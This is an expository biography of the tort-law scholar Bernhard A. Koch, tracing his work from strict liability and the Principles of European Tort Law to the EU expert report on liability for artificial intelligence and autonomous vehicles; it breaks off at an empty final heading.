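# Bernhard A. Koch: career and work in European tort law, from strict liability to artificial intelligence

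## Legal training and the question of liability without fault, 1984 to 2000

Bernhard A. Koch, born in 1966 in Feldkirch in western Austria, is a professor of civil law at the University of Innsbruck. He works mainly on tort law, the rules that decide when someone must compensate another for harm outside a contract, and compares how several legal systems deal with the same kind of accident. He helped to draft the Principles of European Tort Law, non-binding model rules published in 2005. According to his University of Innsbruck profile, he belonged from 2018 to 2020 to the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, whose 2019 report set out how liability law should treat artificial intelligence.

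Tort lawyers come into that discussion because tort law largely settles who bears the cost when a driverless car hits a pedestrian or a diagnostic program misses a tumour. Courts and legislators had faced a similar problem with older machines. Wagner (2012), in *Strict Liability*, ties modern liability without fault to the industrial revolution. Prussia passed an early statute on railway operators in 1838, and German legislators later added separate rules for cars, aeroplanes, nuclear power plants and, more recently, genetic engineering. Koch wrote his doctoral thesis about the disorder this piecemeal approach had caused.

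### What an injured person has to prove

Koch (1992) opens his argument in *Die Sachhaftung* with an accident from Wilhelm Busch's picture story about two boys, Max and Moritz. The boys secretly saw through the planks of a small wooden footbridge. It breaks when a tailor crosses it, and he falls into the water, becomes ill, and wants someone to pay for his treatment. Under the German Civil Code, he must show that he suffered damage, that the boys caused it, and that they acted intentionally or carelessly. The last requirement is fault, and lawyers call a claim that depends on it fault liability. The tailor can show fault because the boys sawed through the planks on purpose.

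Koch then changes the cause so that ordinary weather has rotted the planks over the years and the possessor of the land never inspected or treated them. The claim still rests on fault, but the Code presumes it, so the possessor must show that he took proper care. The burden of proof, which determines who loses if a fact cannot be established, has moved from the tailor to the possessor.

In the last version, a gas pipe under the bridge breaks and the gas explodes. Under strict liability, the pipeline's operator must pay for the harm the gas does, unless force majeure (an extraordinary event from outside) caused the harm. The tailor still has to prove his damage and its cause, but whether the operator was careless no longer matters.

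According to Zech (2013) in *Gefährdungshaftung und neue Technologien*, fault liability applies to conduct that the law condemns, whereas strict liability applies to conduct that it allows, such as running a pipeline. Strict liability makes whoever creates the danger pay if harm follows, even if everyone took due care. Under fault liability, the victim of such an accident bears the loss. The difference is often smaller in practice because, as Wagner points out, courts expect more precautions the greater the danger. Fault liability for a very dangerous activity therefore comes close to strict liability, and many scholars speak of a grey area between the two.

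Product liability falls somewhere in that area. In a variant that Koch does not use, the footbridge comes from a factory as a kit and a badly cast bolt snaps. The tailor could then claim against the manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive, which the European Community adopted in 1985 and member states had to write into their national laws. Under the Directive, "producer" covers the maker of the finished product, a component or a raw material, anyone who puts his own name on the product, and the importer who brings it into the Community. The victim must prove the damage, a defect in the product and the causal link between them, but not that the producer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. The Directive covers death, personal injury and, above a threshold of €500, damage to other property. It does not cover damage to the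 product itself or to property in commercial use.

Mayrhofer (2023), in *Außervertragliche Haftung für fremde Autonomie*, a Munich dissertation on liability for autonomous agents, sets out the producer's main defences under the German statute. A producer is not liable if he never put the product into circulation, or if it was free of the defect when he did. The maker of a component may avoid liability if the defect comes from the design of the larger product. The most disputed defence, for development risks, applies if the state of science and technology at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Zech describes this defence as a political compromise. Member states could leave it out, but by 2011 only Finland and Luxembourg had done so for all products.

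Wagner argues that product liability is less strict than its reputation suggests. It is strict for manufacturing defects, since the manufacturer pays even for a flawed bolt that no reasonable inspection would have caught. But a court can hardly call a product defective for a poor design or a missing warning without asking what a careful manufacturer would have done, which is in effect a negligence test. Zech similarly reads the development-risk defence as a remnant of a standard of care. He explains the defence by arguing that product liability makes up for manufacturers knowing more about their goods than consumers do, and that there is no such imbalance to correct where nobody could have known of the risk. Statutes on particular technologies serve another purpose. Germany's liability for medicines, a response to the thalidomide disaster, and its liability for genetic engineering both cover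 risks that science could not yet recognise.

### Education and early posts

Koch began studying law at Innsbruck in 1984, a year before the Directive, and earned his *Magister iuris* in 1989. He then began a doctorate at Tübingen in Germany, where a scholarship from the German Academic Exchange Service paid for a year of research. His supervisor, Wolfgang Zöllner, had suggested his thesis topic. While finishing the thesis, Koch worked as a research assistant in Innsbruck and clerked at the city's district and provincial courts. Tübingen awarded him the doctorate *summa cum laude* in 1992. He then spent a year at the University of Michigan in Ann Arbor and received an LL.M. (a postgraduate master's degree in law) in 1993.

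Koch completed his habilitation at Innsbruck in 1998. In German-speaking universities, this is the post-doctoral qualification traditionally needed for a professorship. The candidate submits a second major thesis, which a commission examines with the help of expert reports. Ernst A. Kramer of the University of Basel wrote one of the reports for Koch's habilitation. It gave Koch the *venia docendi*, the right to teach a subject independently, in civil law and comparative law.

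According to the University of Innsbruck's *Curriculum vitae*, Koch held all his Innsbruck posts before 2003 in the Institute for Roman Law, from teaching assistant in 1985, when he was still a student, to associate professor with tenure in 1999. Roman law had some bearing on his subject, since fault liability in Europe descends from a Roman statute, the *lex Aquilia*, and Roman law also included claims that modern lawyers would class as strict, such as those for harm by animals and for objects thrown from a house into the street. But none of the titles he published in those years deals with Roman law, and it would be rash to infer his later views from the institute's name. His first articles, in 1989, were about setting off one debt against another.

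### *Die Sachhaftung* (1992)

The book on strict liability is his Tübingen dissertation, which the law faculty accepted in the winter semester of 1991/92 and which he revised for print. Its title means "liability for things". The usual German term for strict liability is *Gefährdungshaftung*, literally "liability for endangerment", which implies that the defendant is liable because he created or controlled a source of danger. Koch doubted this theory. In the preface he returns to a complaint the jurist Josef Esser made in 1941, that the important strict liability rules had unfortunately grown up outside the Civil Code and were only loosely connected with it. Koch thought fifty years of debate had not changed this. He therefore asked whether the concept of danger could, and should, hold these rules together, and set out to divide the cases afresh rather than start from the existing statutes.

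Koch opens his argument with the three broken bridges. The tailor suffers the same harm and receives the same money each time. The legal grounds differ, but the law never leaves the cost with him, the person least to blame for the accident. Koch concludes that all three cases belong in one system for attributing losses, whereas prevailing doctrine treated fault as the rule and strict liability as an exception. He attributes this separation to the influence of the fault principle and challenges its most quotable defender, the nineteenth-century jurist Rudolf von Jhering, who had written that fault, not damage, creates the duty to compensate, just as a chemist will say that oxygen burns and not light. Koch replies that light can arise without oxygen and is still light.

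If the tailor should not bear the loss, someone else should, but this does not yet explain why it should be the pipeline operator rather than, say, the tailor's health insurer. Koch looks to causation to identify who should be liable. His third chapter takes the principle that whoever causes harm must answer for it, extends it to harm that comes about through another person or a thing, and then works out its limits.

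His practical complaint is easier to accept. He observes that legislators declare few things dangerous, and mostly after the courts have struggled to fit the accidents under fault. In Germany, a chairlift operator is liable regardless of fault if the cable snaps, but a skier injured when the cable of a drag lift snaps may have to prove that somebody breached a duty of care. German courts cannot easily close such gaps because, as Wagner reports, they refuse to extend a strict liability statute to similar cases by analogy, though Austrian courts are willing to do so.

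Koch proposed basing liability without fault on the part that the thing itself plays in the accident, rather than on danger. In the chapter on his model, he examines when harm has come about "through a thing". His central notion is *Eigendynamik*, the thing's own dynamic in the course of events. He tests it on awkward cases: foreseeable changes in the thing's condition, and things that react to what a person does or fails to do. He then weighs the causal shares of the thing, its keeper, third parties and the victim. Further parts deal with who has to pay and whether the law should cap the amount.

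France offered something of a precedent. Under the Code civil, the custodian of a thing is liable without fault for harm it causes, and on the dominant view the thing need not be dangerous. Koch's comparative chapter covers French lawyers' attempts to limit this liability. One of their criteria, the *dynamisme propre* of the thing, is very close to his own term. The chapter also covers English law, which is far more reluctant to impose liability without fault and still applies negligence to road accidents.

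Wagner, however, uses economics to make a better case than Jhering's for basing strict liability on danger. Both fault liability and strict liability can induce people to take sensible precautions, but only strict liability also makes them consider whether to carry on the activity at all, since they pay even for accidents that care does not prevent. This added incentive is useful for unusually dangerous activities, where considerable harm remains despite due care. Where care is enough to protect others, fault liability is sufficient. On this view, danger is a good reason to treat the gas pipe differently from the planks. Koch discussed economic analysis for about three pages in his introduction and then set it aside, along with environmental liability, insurance law and product liability, a field on which he later wrote a great deal.

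The last chapter compares the model with legal practice for animals, motor vehicles, buildings, energy installations and computers. The passage on computers takes up about two pages of more than 180, too little to make the book an early theory of digital liability. A question from the middle of the book is more relevant to his later work. After discussing cars, Koch asks why lawyers reinterpret what looks like plain human error as the realisation of a danger in the thing. A driverless car has no driver to make an error, so the claim has to rest entirely on the car's own behaviour. The wider problem remains. Oertel (2024) reports in *Strict Liability in the Principles of European Tort Law* that many specialists regard the strict liability rule as the "central building site" of those Principles.

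### Injunctions in American, German and Austrian law

In his next two books, both on contract law, Koch considers whether a court can issue an injunction, an order that stops someone from breaking a contract. The more familiar remedy is money after the breach.

*Unterlassungsklagen im U.S.-amerikanischen Leistungsstörungsrecht* (Koch 1996) describes American law and grew out of research that Koch began at Michigan under Kent Syverud. Its opening cases include a photographer who wants to sell his pictures of a customer's dog to a dog-food company, and a psychiatrist whose book describes a patient in detail without giving the name. American law allows the customer or the patient to prevent this under certain conditions, which the book explains. The conditions originated in England, where the Lord Chancellor granted relief, under what became known as equity, to people whom the ordinary courts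 had turned away or helped too little. American judges therefore still ask whether damages would be adequate before they grant an injunction. Damages may be inadequate because, for instance, nobody can put a figure on the loss or no substitute is available. Koch added a statistical study of how often such claims succeed. He confined himself to description and left the comparison with other legal systems for later.

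Koch's habilitation thesis, *Unterlassungsansprüche aus mietvertraglichen Verboten* (1999), compares how German, Austrian and American law treat three things that a lease may forbid (keeping a pet, putting up an outside aerial, and using the flat for work). German scholars divided contractual duties into main and ancillary ones, and disagreed about whether a party could enforce some of the lesser duties directly. Koch remarks that courts look at the interests at stake and never decide cases by this classification. He argues that any contractual prohibition can support an injunction, and that whether the landlord obtains one depends on comparing the two sides' positions, both as planned in the contract and as they stand once a dispute has arisen.

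In a dispute over a satellite dish, for example, a court weighs the tenant's mother tongue and his other sources of news, along with the look of the building, the risk of damage to it and the fear that every other tenant will want a dish too. Neither party can therefore be sure in advance whether the clause in the lease will hold. Koch tried to reduce this uncertainty by sorting the arguments from the case law into an ordered catalogue. He chose American decisions for the comparison because judges there weighed interests openly but systematically, and he found that they mostly reached similar results using a quite different system of concepts.

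This was thorough training for comparative work. Koch wrote a whole book on one foreign legal system in its own terms before comparing it with anything. He then compared answers to the same dispute, so it hardly mattered that the concepts did not match. In both the 1992 and 1999 theses, he suspects that a classification ("dangerous" thing, "ancillary" duty) settles less than is assumed in legal doctrine.

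The University of Innsbruck's list of Koch's publications contains no book or article on tort law between *Die Sachhaftung* and 2001. According to the European Law Institute, an independent body that drafts and comments on European legislation, he began a two-year leave from Innsbruck that year to work on the subject in Vienna.

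## Drafting European principles and comparing new risks, 2001 to 2013

Koch spent his leave in Vienna at two research bodies that served the same project. According to his University of Innsbruck staff page, *Bernhard A. Koch*, he worked at the European Centre of Tort and Insurance Law (ECTIL) in 2001 and 2002, and then at the Austrian Academy of Sciences' research unit for European tort law until 2003. That year he returned to Innsbruck as professor of civil law, succeeding Heinrich Mayrhofer. He was also deputy director of the Academy's Institute for European Tort Law (ETL) in Vienna from 2004 to 2010.

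The European Group on Tort Law drafted a set of model rules for Europe. The Austrian Academy of Sciences dates the Group, once also known as the Tilburg Group, to 1992. Koch (2003), in *The Work of the European Group on Tort Law*, puts the start in 1993, when Jaap Spier, then a professor at Tilburg in the Netherlands, convened a working group on the limits of liability. ECTIL opened in early 1999 to give the drafting an institutional base. By then the Group was growing well beyond the European Union. Koch explains that it included South Africans because their law blends continental and English traditions, Israelis because their country had experience of turning English case law into a code, and Americans because they knew how to write Restatements, the privately drafted summaries of case law that American courts often follow.

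### How the Group worked

The Group divided tort law into topics, such as causation, damages and fault, and ran a separate project on each. As Koch describes it, a project began with a questionnaire, with one part on theory and the other on hypothetical accidents. The members discussed the questionnaire before it went out. Members or guests of the Group then answered it for their own countries, and the project leaders drew a comparative report from the answers. The members debated this report at a plenary meeting, held at least once a year. A first draft of the rules either came with the report or followed the debate. Between plenary meetings, a smaller drafting committee merged the drafts on the various topics into one text.

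Koch knew from his thesis on leases that lawyers from different countries classify the same facts under different concepts. The hypothetical cases avoided this difficulty. One case in the strict liability questionnaire was based on an English dispute, *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather*, in which solvent from a tannery seeped into the groundwater and contaminated a water company's borehole. A French and an English lawyer could both say whether the company would be compensated, even if they disagreed about what "strict liability" means.

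The members also had to decide how detailed the rules should be. Koch thought that a national legislator could use broad clauses because judges would fill them in from an established tradition, but that a European text would have no such tradition. Each supreme court would read its own values into a word like "equity", and national laws would diverge again unless the European Court of Justice kept intervening. He therefore wanted the text to express the basic value judgments, though without a rule for every specific problem. He also wanted the broadest possible acceptance, so he proposed building on existing law wherever it was satisfactory. The aim of broad acceptance later became an argument against his own draft.

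### Danger as a matter of degree

Koch ran the project on strict liability with Helmut Koziol, a fellow Austrian. It produced fifteen country reports, twelve from Europe and the others from Israel, South Africa and the United States. The comparative report also drew on Bénédict Winiger's paper on international conventions and Michael Faure's economic analysis. According to Koch, the Group treated economic arguments as secondary because its members did not want efficiency alone to settle basic values. The Group discussed strict liability at two meetings in 2000, in Würzburg and Graz, and the volume appeared in 2002.

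The members agreed that one general solution should replace the many rules for separate sources of harm, but they still had to identify what these sources had in common. Koch had doubted in *Die Sachhaftung* that danger could unify the field. The 2003 account treats danger as central again, but as a flexible standard with two elements, the likelihood of harm and its possible extent. A nuclear plant ranks high because an accident, however rare, could cause enormous harm. Koch adds that danger is never the only reason for liability without fault. It also matters who could have avoided the harm, how hard it would be for each side to prove its case, and who benefits from the activity.

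Koch still held, as he had in 1992, that fault liability and strict liability belong to a single system. He describes a continuum along which the defendant's position worsens as the danger rises. At the lower end, more danger only means more duties of care, which the defendant may have breached. Further up, many legal systems presume fault and leave the defendant to disprove it. Beyond that, liability gradually ceases to require fault, but defences remain. The keeper of a domestic animal can typically still avoid liability by proving that he met every objective standard of care. For a greater danger, the defendant would have to prove the utmost care. In extreme cases, force majeure may be the only defence, and some countries allow no defence for nuclear energy.

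Koch thought that force majeure need not always defeat the whole claim. If an extraordinary storm breaks open a factory's chemical tank, for example, the factory's danger and the storm have together caused the harm. People ordinarily bear the general risks of life themselves, and storms are among them, so a court could divide the loss between the operator and the victim according to the weight of the risks on each side.

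The idea behind this is the "flexible system" (*bewegliches System*) of the Austrian jurist Walter Wilburg, who published his main work on it in 1941. In Wilburg's system, as Oertel explains it, the legislator names the relevant considerations and the judge weighs them together in each case, so a very strong reason for liability can make up for a weak one. Under an ordinary rule, by contrast, the claim fails if any condition is missing. Koch and Koziol also wanted the consequences of liability to depend on how strong the reasons for it were. Martín-Casals (2017), in *The ‘Principles of European Tort Law’ (PETL) at the beginning*, presents the system as the Group's way of keeping its rules flexible without making them too vague. The system does make liability harder to predict, which is a disadvantage for a pipeline company, for example, that wants to know before an accident whether it would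 be liable. Koch continued to support the system and defended it in a 2014 essay, "Who's afraid of Walter Wilburg?"

### Why the general clause shrank

Koch and Koziol's first draft had to suit countries whose rules on liability without fault differed widely. French courts imposed it very broadly, while English courts required fault even for road accidents. Germany had what Koch calls a "hodgepodge" of statutes, which covered some risks but left out comparable ones such as motor boats and dams. Koch and Koziol modelled their draft on a Swiss reform bill with a general clause on dangerous activities.

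A majority of the Group accepted the draft at first, then revised it substantially. Koch suggests that different people may have attended the two meetings, and that the draft may have been too radical for some jurisdictions because it abandoned long-established reasoning. He thought this reasoning was incoherent, but he also thought that a text some countries would reject had missed its main purpose. Any clause wide enough to include traffic accidents seemed unacceptable for England, while a clause tied to danger would have removed claims that French courts already allowed. The Group therefore settled on a narrow clause covering the strict liability that English law already recognised, and left national legislators free to go further. Koch admitted that this might not be ideal but thought it went a step beyond many existing systems.

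In *The Dynamics of Tort Law in Europe*, Koch (2022) reports that the Swiss bill failed in Switzerland, but that Turkey, which had adopted the Swiss code in 1926, used large parts of the bill to modernise its own law.

### The rules of 2005

The Group presented the Principles of European Tort Law (PETL) in Vienna in May 2005. In *Principles of European Tort Law*, which contains the text and commentary, Busnelli, Comandé and colleagues describe the PETL as a proposal for a comprehensive system, not just a restatement of what European laws share. Koch was one of the members who signed the volume, and he wrote the commentary on Article 4:202 and Chapters 5 and 7.

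Under the opening article, a person may have to pay for damage caused by his fault, by his abnormally dangerous activity, or by someone working for him in the course of that work. Article 5:101 sets two conditions for calling an activity abnormally dangerous. However carefully people carry it out, it must still pose a risk of damage that is both foreseeable and "highly significant", and it must not be "a matter of common usage". Either the seriousness or the likelihood of the damage can make a risk significant. Liability extends only to damage characteristic of the risk, so the owner of an explosives store would be liable under this article for a blast but not for a visitor's slip on the steps. The two conditions closely follow the American *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, whose co-reporter Michael Green was a member of the Group.

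The requirement about common usage would exclude the gas pipe under the footbridge, Koch's 1992 example of strict liability, from Article 5:101. As Oertel notes, the commentary treats networks that supply the population with energy and water as a matter of common usage. The injured tailor would have to rely instead on Article 5:102, which allows national laws to impose strict liability for other dangerous activities, as German and Austrian statutes do for gas pipelines. Where no statute covers the accident, a court may reason by analogy from a comparable risk, unless national law provides otherwise.

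Some rules on fault cover some of the cases that the narrow clause leaves out. Article 4:201 allows a court to reverse the burden of proving fault if the activity is dangerous enough, and Steininger (2023), in *Art 4:201 PETL*, describes it as the provision for the grey areas between fault and strict liability. Under Article 4:202, a business that uses helpers or technical equipment is liable for harm caused by a defect in the enterprise or its output, unless it proves that it met the required standard of conduct. A defect is any departure from the standards that people may reasonably expect of the enterprise, its products or its services. The victim must still prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them, but need not identify who in the company made the mistake. The Group wrote no separate rule on product liability because the 1985 Directive already covered it.

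Chapter 7 contains the defences. Under Article 7:102, a force of nature or the conduct of a third party may exclude or reduce strict liability if it was unforeseeable and irresistible. Whether it excludes liability or only reduces it depends on how much weight the outside event carries. The final text kept the first draft's graduated approach at least on this point.

### Oertel's criticism

Oertel begins his case against Chapter 5 with a survey of existing law, which finds that most European countries impose strict liability for road traffic, railways and many industrial installations. England, Ireland and Italy still require fault for road accidents, but their courts set the standard of care so high that a driver has almost no excuse. Article 5:101 excludes driving from strict liability because it is a matter of common usage. Oertel concludes that the clause is at best a "lowest common denominator"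 and cannot guide future European law.

Oertel himself proposes a general clause with a list of examples, including vehicles, aircraft and plants that handle hazardous substances. For cases not on the list, a judge would weigh factors such as the likelihood and extent of harm, who benefits, who can insure, and whether the parties endangered each other. An aircraft endangers people on the ground who pose no danger to it, whereas two aircraft in the air endanger each other. Several legal systems apply strict liability when an aircraft harms people on the ground and fault liability when two aircraft collide in the air. Oertel takes the weighing of factors from Wilburg, and his list of examples would give operators some of the certainty that a flexible system alone lacks.

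This is much closer to what Koch and Koziol first wanted than to what the Group adopted. Koch and Oertel disagree less about what makes good law than about the purpose of model rules. If the Principles had to be acceptable everywhere, they could go no further than the English position allowed. But the Group had promised a comprehensive system for the future, and by that measure Oertel has the stronger argument, because the chapter leaves each country's law as it was on the most common source of serious accidents. Permitting courts to reason by analogy is also a weak remedy, since the words "unless national law provides otherwise" may let German courts go on refusing to do so.

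Members of the Group have voiced similar doubts. In *The Ideal Tort Law and the PETL* (2024), Widmer, the only Swiss member to sign the 2005 volume, calls for a simpler system with more strict liability. The paper appeared with Oertel's article in *The Principles of European Tort Law. Where are the Gaps* (2024), a special issue of the Journal of European Tort Law that accompanied the Group's current revision of the Principles.

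### Terrorism, modified crops and medical harm

Between 2004 and 2013 Koch edited or co-edited five comparative volumes on risks that were hard to handle under the usual tort rules. The University of Innsbruck lists him as author or co-author of the comparative analysis in all five and of the Austrian report in three.

The first was *Terrorism, Tort Law and Insurance* (2004). A bomber is usually dead or penniless, so victims have to seek compensation elsewhere, perhaps from an airport that neglected its security checks, an insurer or the state. Koch contributed a comparison of liability rules and, with Stefan Strahwald, a chapter on compensation schemes for victims. In 2006 he wrote a report on the same subject for the Council of Europe's committee on legal cooperation. In his 2022 overview, Koch observes that some harm done over the internet resembles terrorism, because the culprit is hard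 to identify or catch and victims instead claim against those who financed or facilitated the act.

Two volumes dealt with genetically modified crops. The 2008 volume concerned losses such as those that arise when a farmer lawfully grows modified maize and the wind carries pollen to a neighbour who sells his harvest as free of modification. The neighbour's maize is healthy and edible but sells for less. A court must first decide whether this is property damage or pure economic loss, a financial loss without injury to a person or thing, which some legal systems compensate much less readily. Koch added conclusions and recommendations to that study. The 2010 volume covered harm to people, property and the environment.

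*Medical Liability in Europe* followed in 2011, with a German translation a year later. Because patients are usually ill before the doctor makes a mistake, it may be impossible to establish whether proper treatment would have saved them. Koch had written in 2008 about the lost chance of recovery in Austrian law. *Proportional Liability* (2013), which he edited with Israel Gilead and Michael Green, both members of the Group, addressed the wider problem of uncertain causation.

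Proportional liability means that a defendant pays for a share of the harm equal to the probability that he caused it. Suppose a hospital carelessly overlooks a tumour, the patient dies, and the family loses €100,000. Experts estimate a 40% chance that earlier treatment would have saved her. If the court requires proof that the mistake more likely than not caused the death, the family receives nothing, though it would receive the full sum if the chance were 60%. Under proportional liability, the family receives €40,000 at 40% and €60,000 at 60%.

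Proportional awards are most attractive when many cases are considered together. If the hospital makes the same mistake with a hundred such patients, and the probability that it caused the death is 40% in each case, it causes about forty deaths. Proportional awards come to €4 million, which is the loss from forty deaths, whereas the hospital pays nothing under the all-or-nothing rule. But every award is wrong, because about forty families receive less than half of what they lost and about sixty receive money for a death the hospital did not cause. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether one expects tort law to do justice between two parties or to make careless organisations bear the cost of their carelessness.

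The Group had already taken a position in its 2005 Principles. Under Article 3:103, if several activities could each have caused the whole damage and nobody can tell which one did, each counts as a cause in proportion to the likelihood that it did. Under Article 3:106, the victim bears a share of the loss equal to the likelihood that something in his own sphere, such as an existing illness, caused it. Koch also thought that the Austrian Civil Code of 1811 could accommodate proportional liability, and in 2015 he published a chapter on how it works under that code.

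### The Journal and the Yearbook

Koch has been deputy general editor of the *Journal of European Tort Law* since its first year, 2010, and has sat on ECTIL's supervisory board since 2012. He edited or co-edited several volumes of the book series Tort and Insurance Law. He also edited or co-edited two volumes of the *Digest of European Tort Law*, on causation (2007) and damage (2011), which compare leading cases country by country.

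His longest-running task is the report on EU law in the *European Tort Law Yearbook*, which records each year's legislation and judgments across Europe. He has written it for every year since 2001, mostly alone at first and from the 2013 report onwards with Thomas Thiede. Through this work he closely followed the Product Liability Directive and the EU's rules on motor insurance and cross-border accidents.

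In 2022 Koch looked back over 21 Yearbooks, for which national reporters had submitted more than 4,500 cases. He summed up the trend as "more", meaning more kinds of loss, more people entitled to claim, and higher awards. His best example was relatives' grief, which almost every country had come to compensate, most through court decisions, although two needed legislation. Large reforms had achieved less. He suspected that when a legislature replaced an entire civil code, it spent so much energy on other disputes that tort law changed little in practice.

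Koch was also cautious about the Principles. Several supreme courts had taken notice of them and of a second set of model rules, which Christian von Bar, an early member of the Group, had published in 2009. But Koch thought it was hard to measure the influence of either text. Neither was meant as a blueprint for EU legislation, and the EU had not built further work on either. He was not sure that it should, given the EU's mixed experience with the Product Liability Directive.

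Koch did not welcome every attempt to widen liability. A Peruvian farmer had sued the German energy company RWE for 0.47% of the cost of a dam, matching the company's share of global carbon dioxide emissions. The claim divided responsibility by share, somewhat as proportional liability does, but Koch could not see how it would overcome the problem of causation under German law. An appeal court dismissed the claim in May 2025 because the flood risk to the farmer's house was too small, though the judges accepted that a large emitter could in principle be liable.

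In 2022, Koch had no court judgments on artificial intelligence to report. He expected the first ordinary accident claims to involve automated vehicles, and thought these claims would pose little difficulty in countries with strict liability for cars. In those countries, the keeper is liable because the car was involved in the accident, whether or not anyone was driving.

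## From cyber torts to the EU expert group on artificial intelligence, 2014 to 2020

Koch turned to digital harm in 2014, when he edited a special issue of the *Journal of European Tort Law* on wrongs committed over the internet. He opened it with his article *Cyber Torts* (2014), subtitled "Something Virtually New?". Other contributors wrote on topics such as trespass to computer systems and online anonymity. His next titles in the University of Innsbruck's list concern faulty digital goods: "Product Liability for Information in Europe?" (2015), "Produkthaftung für Daten" (product liability for data, 2017) and "Product Liability 2.0 – Mere Update or New Version?", a 2018 lecture that became a book chapter in 2019.

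These titles reflect a difficulty with the Product Liability Directive of 1985, which defines products only as movable objects and electricity. A steering wheel is plainly a product, but lawyers disagreed about whether software, digital maps and updates that a car downloads on the road also qualified.

### Koch on autonomous vehicles

In *Product liability for autonomous vehicles* (2019), the text of a talk he gave in Gdańsk that October, Koch argued, as he had in the 2017 essay, that software developers already count as producers under the Directive. Since others disagreed, he called for an amendment and thought it "unbearable" to leave the question open in a digital single market. In his view, if legislators excluded digital products, they would have to devise another liability regime for them.

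The uncertainty would seldom affect accident victims. If the software in a new car fails, the car as a whole is defective and the victim can claim against the carmaker. The developer's position matters only when the carmaker seeks reimbursement from the developer, and the contract between the two companies will usually settle that. Updates cause more trouble because the moment that counts under the Directive, which Koch calls its "magic moment", is when the producer puts the car into circulation. New data may reach the car years later, without going through the carmaker.

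Koch also doubted that the usual test for a defect, the safety that people may expect, would always work. Buyers of computers and phones already expect flaws and regular patches. Self-learning systems are even harder to assess this way because their makers want them to handle situations nobody planned for, so "it is predictable that it will be unpredictable". An autonomous car must choose what to do before an accident, while a judge decides afterwards what the right choice was. Koch proposed only a minimum standard, that such a car should prevent accidents as far as technically feasible.

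Some lawyers wanted to make the producer prove that the product was free of defects. Koch objected that this would amount to "reallocating the overall risk in disguise". On this view, legislators who want producers to bear more of the risk should say so openly and give reasons. He pointed out that recording devices in the car may give its keeper better evidence than before, though he conceded that the producer remains best able to interpret it.

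There are reasons to hold either the producer or the keeper liable. The producer should prevent defects and knows most about them. The keeper controls the car at the time of the accident, at least in principle, and benefits from the journey. Lawyers often add that a producer can insure against defects and spread the cost over all buyers through the price, but Koch found this less persuasive for cars, since their keepers already have to carry liability insurance. This assessment might change if carmakers ran their own fleets instead of selling cars.

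Koch proposed keeping the victim's claim with the motor insurer, which would pay first and then recover from the producer's insurer if a defect had caused the accident, probably in bulk settlements covering many accidents at once. He justified this by distinguishing the risks of production, which product liability deals with, from the risks of traffic, which the keeper's strict liability deals with. The arrangement spares the victim a technical dispute about software, but it depends on compulsory insurance, which Europe requires for motor vehicles but not for most other machines.

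### The New Technologies Formation

The European Commission set up the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies in March 2018 with two formations. One dealt with the Product Liability Directive, and Koch sat on the other, the New Technologies Formation, which had to assess whether existing liability law suited artificial intelligence, advanced robotics and connected devices. Its sixteen members were mostly academics. They included Ernst Karner, a co-editor of the *European Tort Law Yearbook*, and Christiane Wendehorst, with whom Koch later edited a book on the subject. The formation met ten times between June 2018 and May 2019 and studied cars, smart homes, blockchains, healthcare applications, algorithmic decisions and drones with the help of technical experts.

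The result was the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies' *Liability for Artificial Intelligence and other emerging digital technologies* (2019), a collective text with 34 findings. It cites Koch's work several times but does not identify him as the author of any passage. Its recommendation on the burden of proving a defect goes further than his Gdańsk talk would suggest.

The experts thought that existing national laws gave victims at least basic protection, but they worried about cases in which a victim would receive less than after a comparable accident involving a human being or an older machine. In one of their examples, a retailer's small delivery robot injures a pedestrian in the street, and nobody knows why. The robot may have been defective from the start, the retailer may have failed to install an update, or an employee may have overloaded it. A hacker may have interfered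 with it, teenagers may have jumped onto it for fun, or a tile may have fallen on it from a roof. The experts use the case to discuss causation, but it also shows how their other findings would work.

### The retailer as operator

Under fault liability, the pedestrian would have to show what the retailer did wrong. The experts instead recommend strict liability for technology that operates outside private surroundings and may typically cause significant harm, judged by both its likely frequency and its severity. They have in mind objects of a certain weight that move at a certain speed, and they name delivery robots as candidates. Surgical robots are less suitable because they stay in one place and endanger only a few people, patients whom contract law already protects. The experts reason that people exposed to similar dangers should receive similar protection, and they do not think novelty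 alone justifies strict liability.

Koch and Koziol had measured danger by the same two elements in their work for the European Group on Tort Law. A small delivery robot would probably not be dangerous enough for the Group's final clause, and would certainly fall outside it once such robots were in common usage. The experts made no exception for common usage and treated vehicles as a prime case for strict liability. In this respect their proposal is closer to Koch and Koziol's first draft than to the Group's 2005 text.

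The operator is liable, defined by the experts as the person who controls the risk of the robot's operation and benefits from it. The retailer is an operator because it decides when and where to send the robot and saves a courier's wages. If the manufacturer planned the routes from a central server, kept changing the software and charged a monthly fee, it would be an operator too. The experts call the retailer the frontend operator and the manufacturer the backend operator, and would hold liable whichever has more control over the risk. They preferred control to benefit as the deciding factor because benefit is often hard to quantify.

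A pedestrian can hardly tell who controls a car's software. The experts recognised this problem and wanted legislators to specify the liable operator in advance. For highly automated cars, for instance, a statute could name the provider that runs the system and enters the car in the national register.

Some strict liability laws, like the Group's Principles, may release the defendant if a third party, such as a hacker, intervened. The experts recommended that legislators reconsider such defences, particularly those that assume a human is in control, but did not draft new ones.

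If strict liability did not apply, the pedestrian could still base a claim on fault. A retailer would have to choose a suitable robot, monitor it and maintain it, and would be liable for doing any of these carelessly. The experts also proposed treating the robot like a human helper. If national law makes the retailer pay for a courier's mistake, the retailer should also have to pay for the same mistake by a robot. The experts discussed at length how to judge a machine's mistakes but reached no final conclusion. They found it most convincing to apply the human standard at first and then, once machines cause less harm than people, to compare the machine with similar technology on the market.

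### The manufacturer and its updates

Suppose the robot left the factory in good order, but an update the manufacturer sent a year later made it brake too late. Under the 1985 Directive, the manufacturer could argue that the defect did not exist when it put the robot into circulation. The experts would deny it this defence for as long as it controlled the updates, and would treat a defect in the code like one in the brakes. The manufacturer would also be liable for failing to supply an update that it was obliged to provide and that the robot needed to stay safe.

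The experts also wanted to remove the development-risk defence for undiscoverable defects. They reasoned that a manufacturer who sells a self-learning machine can foresee that it will behave in unexpected ways, and so should not be able to use that unpredictability as a defence.

If the pedestrian has proved that the robot caused the injury, the manufacturer would have to disprove a defect where it would be disproportionately difficult or expensive for the victim to prove the expected level of safety or the failure to reach it. Koch criticised this kind of reversal in Gdańsk, although the experts made theirs conditional. They reasoned that the producer may be able to prove the relevant facts much more easily than the victim.

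### Proof and missing data

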